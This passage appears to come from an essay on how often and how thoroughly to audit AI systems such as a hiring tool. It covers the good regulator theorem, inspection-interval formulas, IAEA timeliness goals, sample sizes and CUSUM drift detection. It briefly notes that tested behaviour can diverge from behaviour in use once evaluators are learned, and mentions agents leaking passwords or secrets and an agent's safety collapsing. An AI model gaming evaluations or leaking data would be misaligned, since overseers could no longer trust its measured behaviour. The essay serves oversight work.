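Auditors who know a system well can choose better tests, but the good regulator theorem doesn't prove that they need such knowledge. Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. This is narrower than the slogan people usually quote, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Later results come closer to the slogan, under conditions that partly fit an auditor who visits rarely.

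### The theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system in some state *S*, a regulator that makes a response *R*, and an outcome *Z*. The state and the response together determine the outcome, and each state has a fixed probability. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state. The best regulators are those that make the entropy of the outcomes, *H*(*Z*), as small as possible, so that outcomes vary as little as possible. The theorem is that the simplest of these regulators follows a function from states to responses:

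*R* = *h*(*S*)

"Simplest" means the regulator doesn't choose at random between responses when one would do. To shorten the proof, Conant and Ashby also assume that all the best regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

Suppose that after an update, the hiring tool scores applicants with career gaps correctly, 2 points too low or 2 points too high, each with probability 1/3. The employer can see which has happened and can respond in three ways. The table shows the error that remains after each response.

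| Scores after the update | Leave alone | Add 2 points | Subtract 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| 2 points too low | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 points too high | +2 | +4 | 0 |

Suppose the employer always corrects wrong scores, but tosses a coin to decide whether to leave a right score alone or add 2 points to it. The error is then 0 in five cases out of six and +2 in the other, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. The less often the employer adds points to right scores, the lower the entropy, because an error of 0 becomes even more likely. The entropy reaches zero when the employer stops adding points.

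The general proof works the same way. If a regulator sometimes gets two different outcomes in the same state, moving a little probability towards the outcome that is more common overall lowers the entropy, so that regulator wasn't one of the best. All the responses that a best regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. There may be several such responses, as when the employer tosses a coin between adding the 2 points in the software and adding them in a spreadsheet. Keeping only one response for each state changes no outcome and gives the function *h*.

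### Why many readers find it weak

A function from states to responses is a very minimal model. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that it can give the same response in every state. If the employer can always return to an old version of the tool, doing so after every update produces the same outcome each time. By the theorem's standard, the employer then has a "model" of the updates even though nobody has examined them.

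The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the system's state directly, as John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). This matters for auditing because most of an auditor's job is finding out what state the system is in.

Outcomes with low entropy are consistent, but they may be consistently bad. Suppose the employer can only leave scores alone or add 2 points, and that updates make scores 2 points too high in 50% of cases, leave them right in 30% and make them 2 points too low in 20%. The employer corrects the low scores by adding 2 points. Leaving the right scores alone then gives an entropy of 1 bit. Adding 2 points to them as well gives 0.72 bits, because 80% of scores end up 2 points too high. If 20% of scores were too high and 50% too low, leaving the right scores alone would give the lower entropy. *A Straightforward Explanation* is therefore wrong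 to claim that the best regulator never depends on how common each state is. Conant and Ashby had noted that when these frequencies change slowly, the regulator's model has to change too.

They also conceded that some regulators that aren't models are equally successful, but called them unnecessarily complex. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) judges the theorem correct but trivial. That seems fair for the mathematics, though the slogan has had far more influence than the mathematics justifies.

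### When a regulator has to keep information

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator has only evidence about the system's state, such as test results. If two sets of results imply the same probabilities for the system's possible states, the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It behaves as if it had calculated those probabilities, though it may not actually do so. Wentworth proved this for regulators that maximise the average value of the outcome, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves it for those that minimise entropy.

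The second step adds a delay between learning and deciding. A regulator must then keep a real model if four conditions hold:

1. It makes the best possible decisions.
2. Some information arrives early, and the regulator has to store it until it decides.
3. Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. Later information can pose many different problems. Whenever two sets of early evidence imply different probabilities for the system's states, at least one of these problems must have a different best answer.

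Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the system's states. It must keep everything that might matter to a future problem, and it discards the rest because it must also store as little as possible.

Suppose an auditor tests the hiring tool in January and must judge a complaint in November from the January notes alone. The notes must cover everything a complaint could be about, which might be only career gaps or might also include nurses, older applicants and foreign degrees. An auditor who can test the live tool in November needs much less in the notes, because they can run the relevant tests when the complaint arrives. No real auditor decides perfectly or keeps the shortest possible notes, so the theorem applies only by analogy, but real auditors have the same reason to store knowledge.

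Stored knowledge also goes out of date. At 0.9 changes a year, roughly the average rate in the study of hosted models, the chance that the model tested in January is still unchanged ten months later is 47%. Suppose the January tests left the auditor 95% sure that the tool was free of a certain bias, and that 70% of changed versions are free of it. By November the auditor should be about 82% sure (0.47 × 95% + 0.53 × 70%). A complete record of changes would show whether the January tests still apply, so the auditor could replace this average with 95% if they do or 70% if they don't, but it wouldn't show whether the tool is biased.

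### The internal model principle

Engineers have a related result about control over time, which Francis and Wonham developed in the 1970s. According to Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, a controller that works by error feedback and regulates perfectly must contain a model of whatever outside process it is tracking. The argument runs as follows:

1. With error feedback, the outside world affects the controller only when there is an error.
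2. Under perfect regulation there is no error, so the controller runs without any outside input.
3. The outside process keeps changing, and the controller has to keep matching it.
4. The controller must therefore generate the matching changes itself, which requires a copy of the outside process.

The proof also assumes that the whole system settles at its target from any starting point, and that differences in the outside process eventually show up in the controller. Wonham's illustration comes from Mark Twain, whose teacher on the Mississippi told him to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one before his eyes.

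Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, consider the first assumption quite strong. It fails whenever a controller has to keep reacting to random disturbances to stay within a margin of error, as an employer watching a noisy fairness score does. The principle makes most sense for regular changes. If the scores shift every summer because new graduates apply, an employer who knows the pattern can correct for it in advance. But a supplier's updates rarely follow a pattern that the employer could model.

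### Models in recent work

A common objection to the slogan is that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) answer this objection by redefining "having a model". They prove that an observer can describe any successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. Under this description, the regulator "believes", in each of its internal states, that its surroundings are in one of the conditions from which it will stay on target. But the observer supplies the description, and it may be trivial. A doorstop that keeps a door open counts as having a model, which consists of a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

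*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding definition, in which a model must predict what each action will lead to. The paper proves that an agent must have learned such a model if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need one. An employer who simply suspends the tool whenever a check fails is arguably closer to the second kind of agent.

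The proof includes a method that auditors of AI agents might use, because it extracts the model by questioning the agent from outside. The auditor offers the agent two goals: make some event happen at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or more than *k* times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is pursuing, and a capable agent picks the easier one. The auditor repeats this with higher values of *k* until the agent switches. If it switches at about 30 out of 100, the event has a probability of about 30% per attempt. For an event with true probability *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

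√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

where *n* is now the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and *δ* is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With *P* = 0.5, *n* = 51 and *δ* = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth. With *n* = 201 it is within about 0.05.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment, though randomness makes the estimates less accurate. Both papers assume that the environment follows fixed rules. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, far smaller than the environments commercial agents deal with. The method also shows only what an agent knows about its environment, not whether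 it will behave well there.

### What an auditor needs to know

*Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem* (2025) treats an AI evaluator as a regulator whose outcome is a "pass" or "fail", and suggests that evaluators must become more complicated as AI systems do. A reply to the post argues that hidden properties are hard to measure in any science, and that the solution is to measure simple things and validate the measurements thoroughly. The reply is more convincing, because the theorem requires only a function from states to verdicts, which can be very simple. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model needs to capture only what matters for its purpose.

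The greater danger is probably an auditor whose model describes an earlier version of the system. An auditor relying on an old model of DeepSeek, for example, would have missed the bias that moved from amounts to decisions. Developers can make the same mistake, as Anthropic's engineers did when they removed the workaround that was hiding a compiler bug. Familiar tests can also become less useful because companies learn what evaluators look for. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) warns that measured behaviour may then differ greatly from behaviour in use. Both problems are reasons to include some tests in each audit that don't depend on earlier findings.

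Auditors can also guess less by using more kinds of evidence. *The limits of black-box evaluations* distinguishes black-box evaluations, which examine only inputs and outputs, from white-box evaluations, which also look inside the model. Logs and change records add evidence that neither provides.

| Evidence | What it can show | What the auditor must already know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
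| Outside queries | How the system answers now | Which questions to ask | The Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour's inactivity |
| Weights, prompts, filters and code | Possible causes, including some that no test has triggered | How to interpret them | Effects that depend on real users or on the load on the servers |
| Logs | What the system did for real users | Which patterns indicate a fault | Secrets passed between two agents that each kept to their permissions |
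| Change records | What changed, and when | What such a change tends to affect | Changes that nobody recorded, such as an agent's growing memory |

An auditor with access to a model's internals still has to keep up with changes. Richens and colleagues point out that probes, small tools that researchers fit to a model's internal activity, may need retraining after the weights change. The questioning procedure that Richens and colleagues propose stays the same for every agent that meets their assumptions.

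Change records can let an auditor act before errors occur. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow, whose brain makes its body produce more heat when its blood cools. Usually, though, nerves in the skin detect cold air first, and the cow reacts before its blood cools. Regulation that responds to errors always leaves some variation, which regulation that responds to causes can in principle eliminate. An employer who watches only the hiring tool's fairness scores can react only after some applicants have received wrong scores. With advance notice of a new model, the employer could test it before it scores anyone.

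### Information without success

Conant and Ashby's theorem can't determine how often to audit a system, because it deals with one state, one response and one outcome, and doesn't include time. It also can't determine how much access an auditor needs, because it assumes that the regulator sees everything.

A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004 comes closer to a minimum for information. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains it by comparing a regulator that can see something of the present state with one that acts blindly:

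reduction in entropy ≤ best blind reduction + *I*

Here *I* is the information, in bits, that the regulator's response carries about the state. Each bit of improvement over the best blind policy therefore requires at least one bit about the present state, whether it comes from a query, a log or inspection of the weights.

Having the information doesn't guarantee the improvement. In the post's example, a computer picks a string of five bits at random and a player enters another. If they match, the computer outputs all zeros, and otherwise it outputs its own string. A player who can't see the computer's string can reduce the entropy of the output from 5 bits to 4.94 at best, while a player who sees it can copy it and reduce the entropy to zero. But a player who sees the string and flips every bit never matches it, so the entropy stays at 5 bits, worse than the best blind player's result. Similarly,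 even if an auditor described the hiring tool's bias perfectly, the employer could still choose the wrong correction, or none.

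## How far apart can checks be?

If an undetected fault costs about the same every day, the cheapest interval between checks grows with the square root of the cost of a check. For a tool that develops one fault a year, that interval might be about six weeks. If the harm is irreversible, average cost is a poor guide, and the interval must be shorter than the time between the fault and the harm. Maintenance engineers and nuclear inspectors have worked with such limits for decades, but several of the numbers needed to set them for AI systems are still guesses.

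### The square-root rule

Let a check cost *c*, let faults arrive at an average rate of *λ* a day, and let each undetected fault cost *k* a day. With a check every *T* days, checking costs *c*/*T* a day. The average fault waits *T*/2 days for the next check, as *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* notes, so faults cost *λkT*/2 a day. The total is

*c*/*T* + *λkT*/2

A longer interval reduces the cost of checking and increases the cost of faults. The total is lowest where its slope, −*c*/*T*² + *λk*/2, is zero:

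*T* = √(2*c*/(*λk*))

At this interval the company spends as much on checks as it loses to undetected faults.

*Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure* (Munford, 1976) traces the rule to Barlow and Hunter, who in 1960 studied equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as early warning systems. In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan extended the theory to systems whose risk of failure changes with age, and proved that a cheapest schedule exists under fairly general conditions.

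Suppose the hiring tool scores 100 applicants a day, a tenth of them have career gaps, and a fault wrongly rejects one in five of those. That is two people a day. If the employer counts each wrong rejection as a $1,000 loss, *k* is $2,000. With $5,000 per check and one fault a year,

*T* = √(2 × 5,000 × 365 / 2,000) ≈ 43 days

The square root is an approximation to Barlow and Hunter's exact answer, which is 42 days.

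| Check interval | Checks per year cost | Undetected faults per year cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $261,000 | $7,000 | $268,000 |
| 43 days | $42,000 | $43,000 | $85,000 |
| 91 days | $20,000 | $91,000 | $111,000 |
| 365 days | $5,000 | $365,000 | $370,000 |

The employer's interval doesn't need to be exactly 43 days. Doubling or halving it raises the total by only 25%. So does using an estimate of *λ* or *k* that is wrong by a factor of four, because the calculated interval depends on the square root of each. An estimate wrong by a factor of 100 makes the total about five times as high.

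The result also depends on whose losses count. If the employer counts only its own expected loss, say $200 a day, and not the applicants', the best interval rises to 135 days.

### Imperfect and deeper checks

When each check finds a fault with probability *p*, the average delay is *T*(1/*p* − 1/2), which is the earlier formula rearranged. Rodrigues Dias (1990), in *Some approximate inspection policies for a system with imperfect inspections*, derived the matching correction to the interval:

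*T* = √(2*c*/(*λk*)) × √(*p*/(2 − *p*))

If the employer's checks find the fault only half the time, the best interval falls from 43 days to 25, and the yearly total rises from $85,000 to $148,000.

Sengupta proved in 1982 that the wait before the first check should be longer than the later intervals, so equal intervals are not quite the cheapest choice here. Kaio and Osaki (1988) explain in *Inspection policies* that a system that starts in working order has no hidden fault at first, while one that has just passed an imperfect check may have one. In the example, the employer should wait 49 days before the first check and then check every 23 or 24 days. But Rodrigues Dias found that equal intervals cost at most 6% more in a range of cases where checks found at least half of all faults. The longer first wait also depends on the tool starting in working order, which an employer can't assume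 if the launch audit could have missed something.

A more thorough check usually costs more and finds more, so *c* and *p* change together. The table compares four invented checks, each at its own best interval.

| Check | Cost | Chance of finding the fault | Best interval | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | $1,000 | 20% | 6 days | $115,000 |
| Standard | $5,000 | 50% | 25 days | $148,000 |
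| Deep | $10,000 | 90% | 55 days | $134,000 |
| Very deep | $50,000 | 99% | 134 days | $273,000 |

The deep check has a lower yearly total than the standard one, although each check costs twice as much. The quick check has the lowest total, but only because the formula assumes that each repeat has a new 20% chance of finding any fault. If one fault in ten is of a kind that the quick check can never find, and lasts a year until someone notices it another way, the quick check's yearly total rises to about $182,000, well above the total for a deep check that covers such faults.

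False alarms add to the cost of checking. If one check in twenty raises a false alarm that costs $20,000 to investigate, the average cost of a check rises from $5,000 to $6,000. For a check that never misses a fault, the best interval then rises from 43 days to 47.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that faults arrive at random, but many arrive with updates. Suppose the supplier updates the hiring tool four times a year and one update in four introduces a fault. That is still one fault a year, so the rule gives the same answer as before, a check every 43 days at a total cost of $85,000 a year. If the supplier announces its updates, the employer can instead check after each one. The checks would cost $20,000 a year, and losses from the fault would add about $4,000 if each check takes two days. Badly timed checks are much worse. A quarterly check on the day before each update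 would leave every fault in place for almost three months. If the supplier doesn't announce updates, the employer could use one of the cheap tests for changes to decide when to run a check.

Sometimes the risk stays high for a while after an update, for example because users are still trying out new features. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats checks as so frequent that their rate can vary smoothly over time. In Munford's account of this method, the best number of checks per day is √(*kh*/(2*c*)), where *h* is the fault rate at that moment. So if faults are nine times as likely in the month after an update, the employer should check three times as often that month, or about every 14 days.

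Checks should get closer together when a system's risk keeps rising with age, as may happen with an agent that accumulates memory. Kaio and Osaki worked out the cheapest schedule for such a system with an average life of 200 days, when a check costs as much as 20 days of undetected failure. The first check comes after 123 days, and the next three follow at intervals of 77, 70 and 67 days. Three simpler methods came within 0.5% of the lowest cost. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that engineers have found a similar result for a single component of a structure such as a bridge, where checking on fixed dates, or whenever the estimated risk passes a threshold, does about as well as a full optimisation. An employer probably loses little by keeping the timetable simple.

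The daily loss may also change over time. If it starts at zero and grows by *g* each day, the best interval becomes ∛(3*c*/(*λg*)). With *g* at $100 and the other numbers unchanged, that is 38 days.

Checks are worth less when a fault would be discovered without them. Suppose users report it at a random time, after 30 days on average. On any given day there is about an 8% chance that an unreported fault is present, and finding it saves an average of another 30 days of losses, or $60,000. A perfect check is then worth about $4,900, slightly less than it costs. Checks can also cost more than they save when a fault ends by itself. A fault that always lasts 25 days costs $50,000, and no schedule of $5,000 checks would bring the yearly total for losses and checks below that, although the employer may still want to know whom the fault affected.

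Repair is rarely instant, and in the earlier timeline the employer took 28 days to make the repair after the alarm, which adds $56,000 to the cost of each fault. This doesn't change the best interval, because the repair takes just as long however often the employer checks. But with checks every 43 days, the average wait for a check is only about 21 days, so the employer may gain more from faster repairs than from more frequent checks.

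Sometimes nobody can estimate the fault rate. Munford describes a solution, published by Derman in 1961, that minimises the worst-case cost and assumes only that a fault will occur by some final date. The intervals generally get shorter, because the employer has already paid for more checks by the time a late fault occurs. If the final date is one year away, the first interval is about 41 days and the last about 4. The employer then pays at most about $88,000, compared with up to $125,000 for checks every 43 days.

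### Irreversible harm

Averaging how long faults last treats one fault that lasts 200 days as no worse than ten that last 20 days each. That may be reasonable for losses that the company can refund, but not for those it can't, such as a job that has gone to someone else. If checks run every 25 days and each finds half of the faults present, faults last 37 days on average, but one in eight lasts at least 75.

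For harm of this kind, the employer needs a limit:

*T* + *A* + *R* < *H*

Here *A* is the time to analyse an alarm, *R* is the time to repair the fault, and *H* is the time from the start of the fault to unacceptable harm. Suppose the employer fills its vacancies 60 days after the tool scores the applicants, and can reconsider anyone until then. If analysis and repair take 14 days each, checks must be less than 32 days apart.

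That is enough only if a check never misses. To have at least a 95% chance of finding the fault in time, the employer has to fit several weaker checks into the same 32 days.

| Chance that one check finds the fault | Checks needed in 32 days | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 32 days |
| 80% | 2 | 16 days |
| 50% | 5 | 6 days |

These figures again assume that the checks succeed or fail independently of one another. If the employer can suspend the tool on the day of an alarm, the 28 days for analysis and repair no longer have to be subtracted, and all the intervals in the table nearly double.

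If analysis and repair alone take longer than *H*, no interval between checks is short enough. For example, an agent that can email passwords to a stranger might do serious harm within a minute. In that case, the company has to test the agent before use, take away its access to email, or install a filter that blocks such emails automatically.

Nakagawa (1980) used another kind of limit for a standby electric generator, which has to work when the power fails. Checks must be frequent enough to keep the probability that the generator has already failed below a chosen maximum. If the hiring tool develops faults at random, one a year on average, and the employer wants no more than a 5% chance that it is faulty on any day, the employer would have to check it every 19 days, assuming that checks catch every fault and repairs are instant. The employer doesn't have to put a price on harm to use this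 method, but still has to know the fault rate.

### Warning time in maintenance

Maintenance engineers often set the interval between checks by how much warning they get before a machine fails. This is part of reliability-centred maintenance, which United Airlines was the first to describe in full. According to Heap in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, every scheduled task needs an identifiable reason.

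The P-F interval is the time between the first detectable sign of a problem (P, for potential failure) and the failure itself (F). A common rule is to check every half interval. If a bearing starts to vibrate eight weeks before it seizes, engineers check it every four weeks. Even if the vibration starts just after a check, the next one leaves them about four weeks to replace the bearing. For critical equipment, some standards use a quarter of the interval, according to Reliamag's *P-F Curve Fundamentals*.

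Reliabilityweb's *RCM On Condition Task Interval Determination* requires that the warning time be fairly consistent, that engineers be able to check at intervals shorter than that, and that the time left after a check be long enough to be useful.

The P-F interval determines how often engineers must check a machine to catch a failure in time, and Maintenance World points out that it doesn't depend on how often the machine fails. A bearing that fails once in twenty years may give the same eight weeks' warning as one that fails every year. In the square-root rule, the fault rate matters as much as the daily loss, because that rule is used to work out how much checking is worth paying for.

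Some AI faults give warning, as ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" did. But the agent whose safety collapsed at round 60 gave no sign beforehand, and a faulty update can do its full damage from the first request. Such faults have no useful P-F interval, and the time that matters is the time between the fault and the harm.

### Timeliness goals in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. It has to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to respond, so it bases the timing of its checks on how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The table shows estimates of that time alongside the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary.

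| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in fresh compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The estimates are deliberately cautious. They assume that the country has already built its factories, practised the process, and made and tested the other parts of the bomb. The IAEA accepts longer detection times where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

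Even so, the goal for the most dangerous material is longer than the time needed to use it. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calls this puzzling. He considers 7–10 days a realistic estimate of that time, since Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also argues that even a month leaves too little time for diplomatic pressure to stop a country. In terms of the limit above, *T* alone exceeds *H*, even without the time needed to analyse the alarm and respond.

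Inspectors don't always meet the goals either. Cochran blames limited resources and resistance from member countries. In 2000 the IAEA fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of the facilities that held material directly usable in weapons, according to the think tank FDD (2017).

More frequent inspections don't help when the measurements are too coarse. Cochran estimates that a pilot plant processing 80 tonnes of used fuel a year can't account for about 4–8 kg of its plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. A country could hide a bomb's worth of plutonium in the measurement error over about a year, or over about a month at a plant ten times the size. An employer auditing an AI tool has the same problem if the tool's fairness score varies by more than the bias the employer is looking for.

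The IAEA also plans separately for theft all at once and theft in small amounts over time. Inspectors check for a sudden loss several times a year, and compare the full accounts over a longer period to find a gradual one. An auditor could likewise check an AI system often for sudden faults, and compare its behaviour over a longer period to find gradual drift.

By the time of its 2022 glossary, the IAEA had replaced standard schedules for each type of facility with a separate plan for each country. A plan can set a target, such as a minimum probability of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of material within a given period. This is more useful than an interval alone, because monthly inspections that couldn't detect a loss would still satisfy a monthly interval. An AI audit could have a similar target, such as a 90% chance of finding a given bias within 30 days.

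The comparison is weakest on what sets the deadline. Physics and industrial experience limit how fast a country can make bomb parts, but there is no comparable limit on how fast a faulty AI system can do harm. That speed depends on what the system does, how many people use it and whether anyone checks its decisions.

### Known inputs and guesses

| Input | What a company can find out | What it still has to guess |
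|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check, *c* | The price of automatic tests or an auditor's quote | The staff time that alarms will take |
| Fault rate, *λ* | How often hosted models change (a little less than once a year on average) | What share of changes do harm |
| Daily loss, *k* | How many people the system handles | How many a fault would harm, and how much that should count |
| Detection power, *p* | How many planted faults a check finds | How well it finds faults nobody thought to plant |
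| Analysis and repair, *A* and *R* | How long past incidents took | How long an unfamiliar fault will take |
| Time to harm, *H* | Fixed dates, such as the day a job is filled | Most other cases |

The cost of a check is the best known of these. The estimate of detection power is the easiest to improve, because an employer can make altered copies of the tool's prompt or scores and count how many a check flags. The fault rate is harder to estimate, because measured rates of change include harmless changes and incident reports leave out unnoticed faults.

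Suppose the employer can only estimate that the hiring tool develops between one fault every five years and two a year, and that each fault costs between $200 and $20,000 a day. With perfect checks at $5,000 each, the best interval could be anything from 10 days to 10 months. At $50 a check, roughly the price of one run of a cheap benchmark, the range is one day to one month. If a $50 check can find the fault, the employer could check every day for about $18,000 a year without knowing the fault rate.

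## How many tests does one check need?

A system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure probably fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases like those tested. Finding out whether a failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 tests before the change and 2,300 after it. A $50 check may not cover that many tests, especially if a person has to judge each answer. An employer who checks often can partly compensate by combining the results of many small checks, but only with a method that limits false alarms.

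### Clean results and rare faults

Suppose the hiring tool fails each test independently with probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, that is just under 5%, so after 3,000 clean tests an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, *n* clean tests give an upper bound of about

3/*n*

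By the statistical rule of three, 200 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.5%. Audit reports should always give the number of tests, because a clean result from a smaller sample supports a weaker claim. If one test fails, the auditor needs about 4,700 tests in total to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared eight widely used sets of AI tests with this standard. The largest has 2,100 questions, and a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 would still pass every question 12% of the time. On AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, the same model would pass every test 59% of the time. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, 299 tests are enough to meet the standard, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

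Test authors often write a few scenarios and vary the wording, and a model that fails one version of a scenario will tend to fail the others. *n* tests are therefore worth only about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *m* is the number of versions of each scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. If an auditor runs 25 versions of each of 120 scenarios and the correlation is 0.1, the 3,000 tests are worth about 880 independent ones. If the system passes them all, the auditor can conclude only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 300.

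Auditors still need some repeats, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer gave the same verdict as the majority of 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and the paper recommends at least three answers per prompt. But *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that a few prompts accounted for most failures, while 82% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three tries. An auditor with a fixed number of tests should probably cover many scenarios first, then repeat the ones that look unstable.

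### Finding a change

To compare a failure rate *p*₁ before a change with *p*₂ after it, an auditor needs about this many tests in each sample:

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real change.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Tests in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
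| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

An employer who already knows from long records that the old rate was 1% can skip the first sample and needs only about 1,000 new tests to detect a rise to 2%. Suppose this employer can run 12,000 tests a year. The table shows three ways to divide them. In each, the employer sets the alarm level so that false alarms occur roughly once every two years.

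| Schedule | Tests per check | Failures that raise an alarm | Chance of finding a rise to 2% | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 3,000 | 36 | Over 99% | 46 days |
| Monthly | 1,000 | 16 | 84% | 21 days |
| Weekly | 231 | 7 | 18% | 35 days |

Weekly checks take longer than monthly ones to detect a real rise here because each includes too few tests to distinguish a rise from chance. On a fixed budget, checking more often eventually makes detection slower.

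### False alarms in repeated tests

An hourly test at the 5% level raises about 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged system. If each costs $20,000 to investigate, that comes to almost $9 million.

If an auditor repeats an ordinary significance test after every interaction and stops at the first significant result, the test is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the problem on scores from an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Repeating an ordinary test after each new score, which Li calls the industry default, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

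The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of checks. To keep that chance at 5% over a year of hourly checks, the employer must allow each check only a 0.0006% chance. Comparing a rate of 1% with one of 2% then takes about 8,500 tests per sample instead of 2,300, and the employer would need a new sample every hour. The correction works well for a one-off audit that makes 20 comparisons, but poorly for continuous monitoring, because each hourly check uses none of the evidence from earlier hours.

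### A running score

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence forward. After each interaction, it updates a score *S*:

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + ln(*f*₁/*f*₀))

Here *f*₁ is the probability of the latest result if the system is faulty, and *f*₀ is its probability if the system is healthy. The score tends to fall while the system is healthy, but can't go below zero, so a long healthy period doesn't delay a later alarm. Once a fault begins, the score climbs and triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold *b*.

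For a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Each failure adds ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693 to the score.
2. Each success subtracts ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.010.
3. At a failure rate of 1%, these changes lower the score by an average of 0.31 per 100 interactions. At 2%, they raise it by 0.39.
4. The average time between false alarms is more than e^*b* interactions, as Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show. Setting *b* to ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 therefore keeps false alarms below one per million interactions on average.
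5. Climbing to 13.8 at a rate of 0.39 per 100 interactions takes about 3,500 interactions.

For a tool that scores 100 applicants a day, that is five weeks. The threshold is cautious, and the delay would fall to roughly 1,800 interactions if the employer used simulations to find the threshold that gives exactly one false alarm per million.

Larger changes are much easier to find. The table uses the same cautious threshold, with the score designed for the change in each row.

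| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Average delay in interactions |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 12,600 |
| 2% | 3,500 |
| 5% | 330 |
| 10% | 100 |

Reducing false alarms from at most one per thousand interactions to at most one per million only doubles the delay, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the false alarm rate. Wang and Xie also give a lower limit on the delay. CUSUM reaches this limit when false alarms are very rare, so no other method can then do much better. This assumes that the auditor knows the probabilities of each result before and after the change. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a similar limit for auditors who don't know these probabilities exactly, and show that a method can reach it when tracking the average of a score with a fixed range.

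If the 12,000 tests a year were spread evenly over the days, CUSUM would find the rise to 2% in about 25 days at a similar false alarm rate. That is no better than the monthly check. But CUSUM would find a jump to 10% in about two days, whereas the next monthly check would be 15 days away on average.

*KAISEN* (2026) tested different CUSUM thresholds for detecting changes in how fairly disease-risk models treated different groups of patients. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms over 48 simulated runs from 59 to 11. The number of runs in which CUSUM detected the change fell only from 41 to 38, and the median detection delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods.

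The measure used to compute a score can matter more than how the score accumulates. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM, which adds up evidence over successive tokens, to find the point in an answer where a language model starts making things up. Switching to a better measure for each token shortened the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding up the evidence shortened it by another 4.5.

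### Tests an auditor can stop at any time

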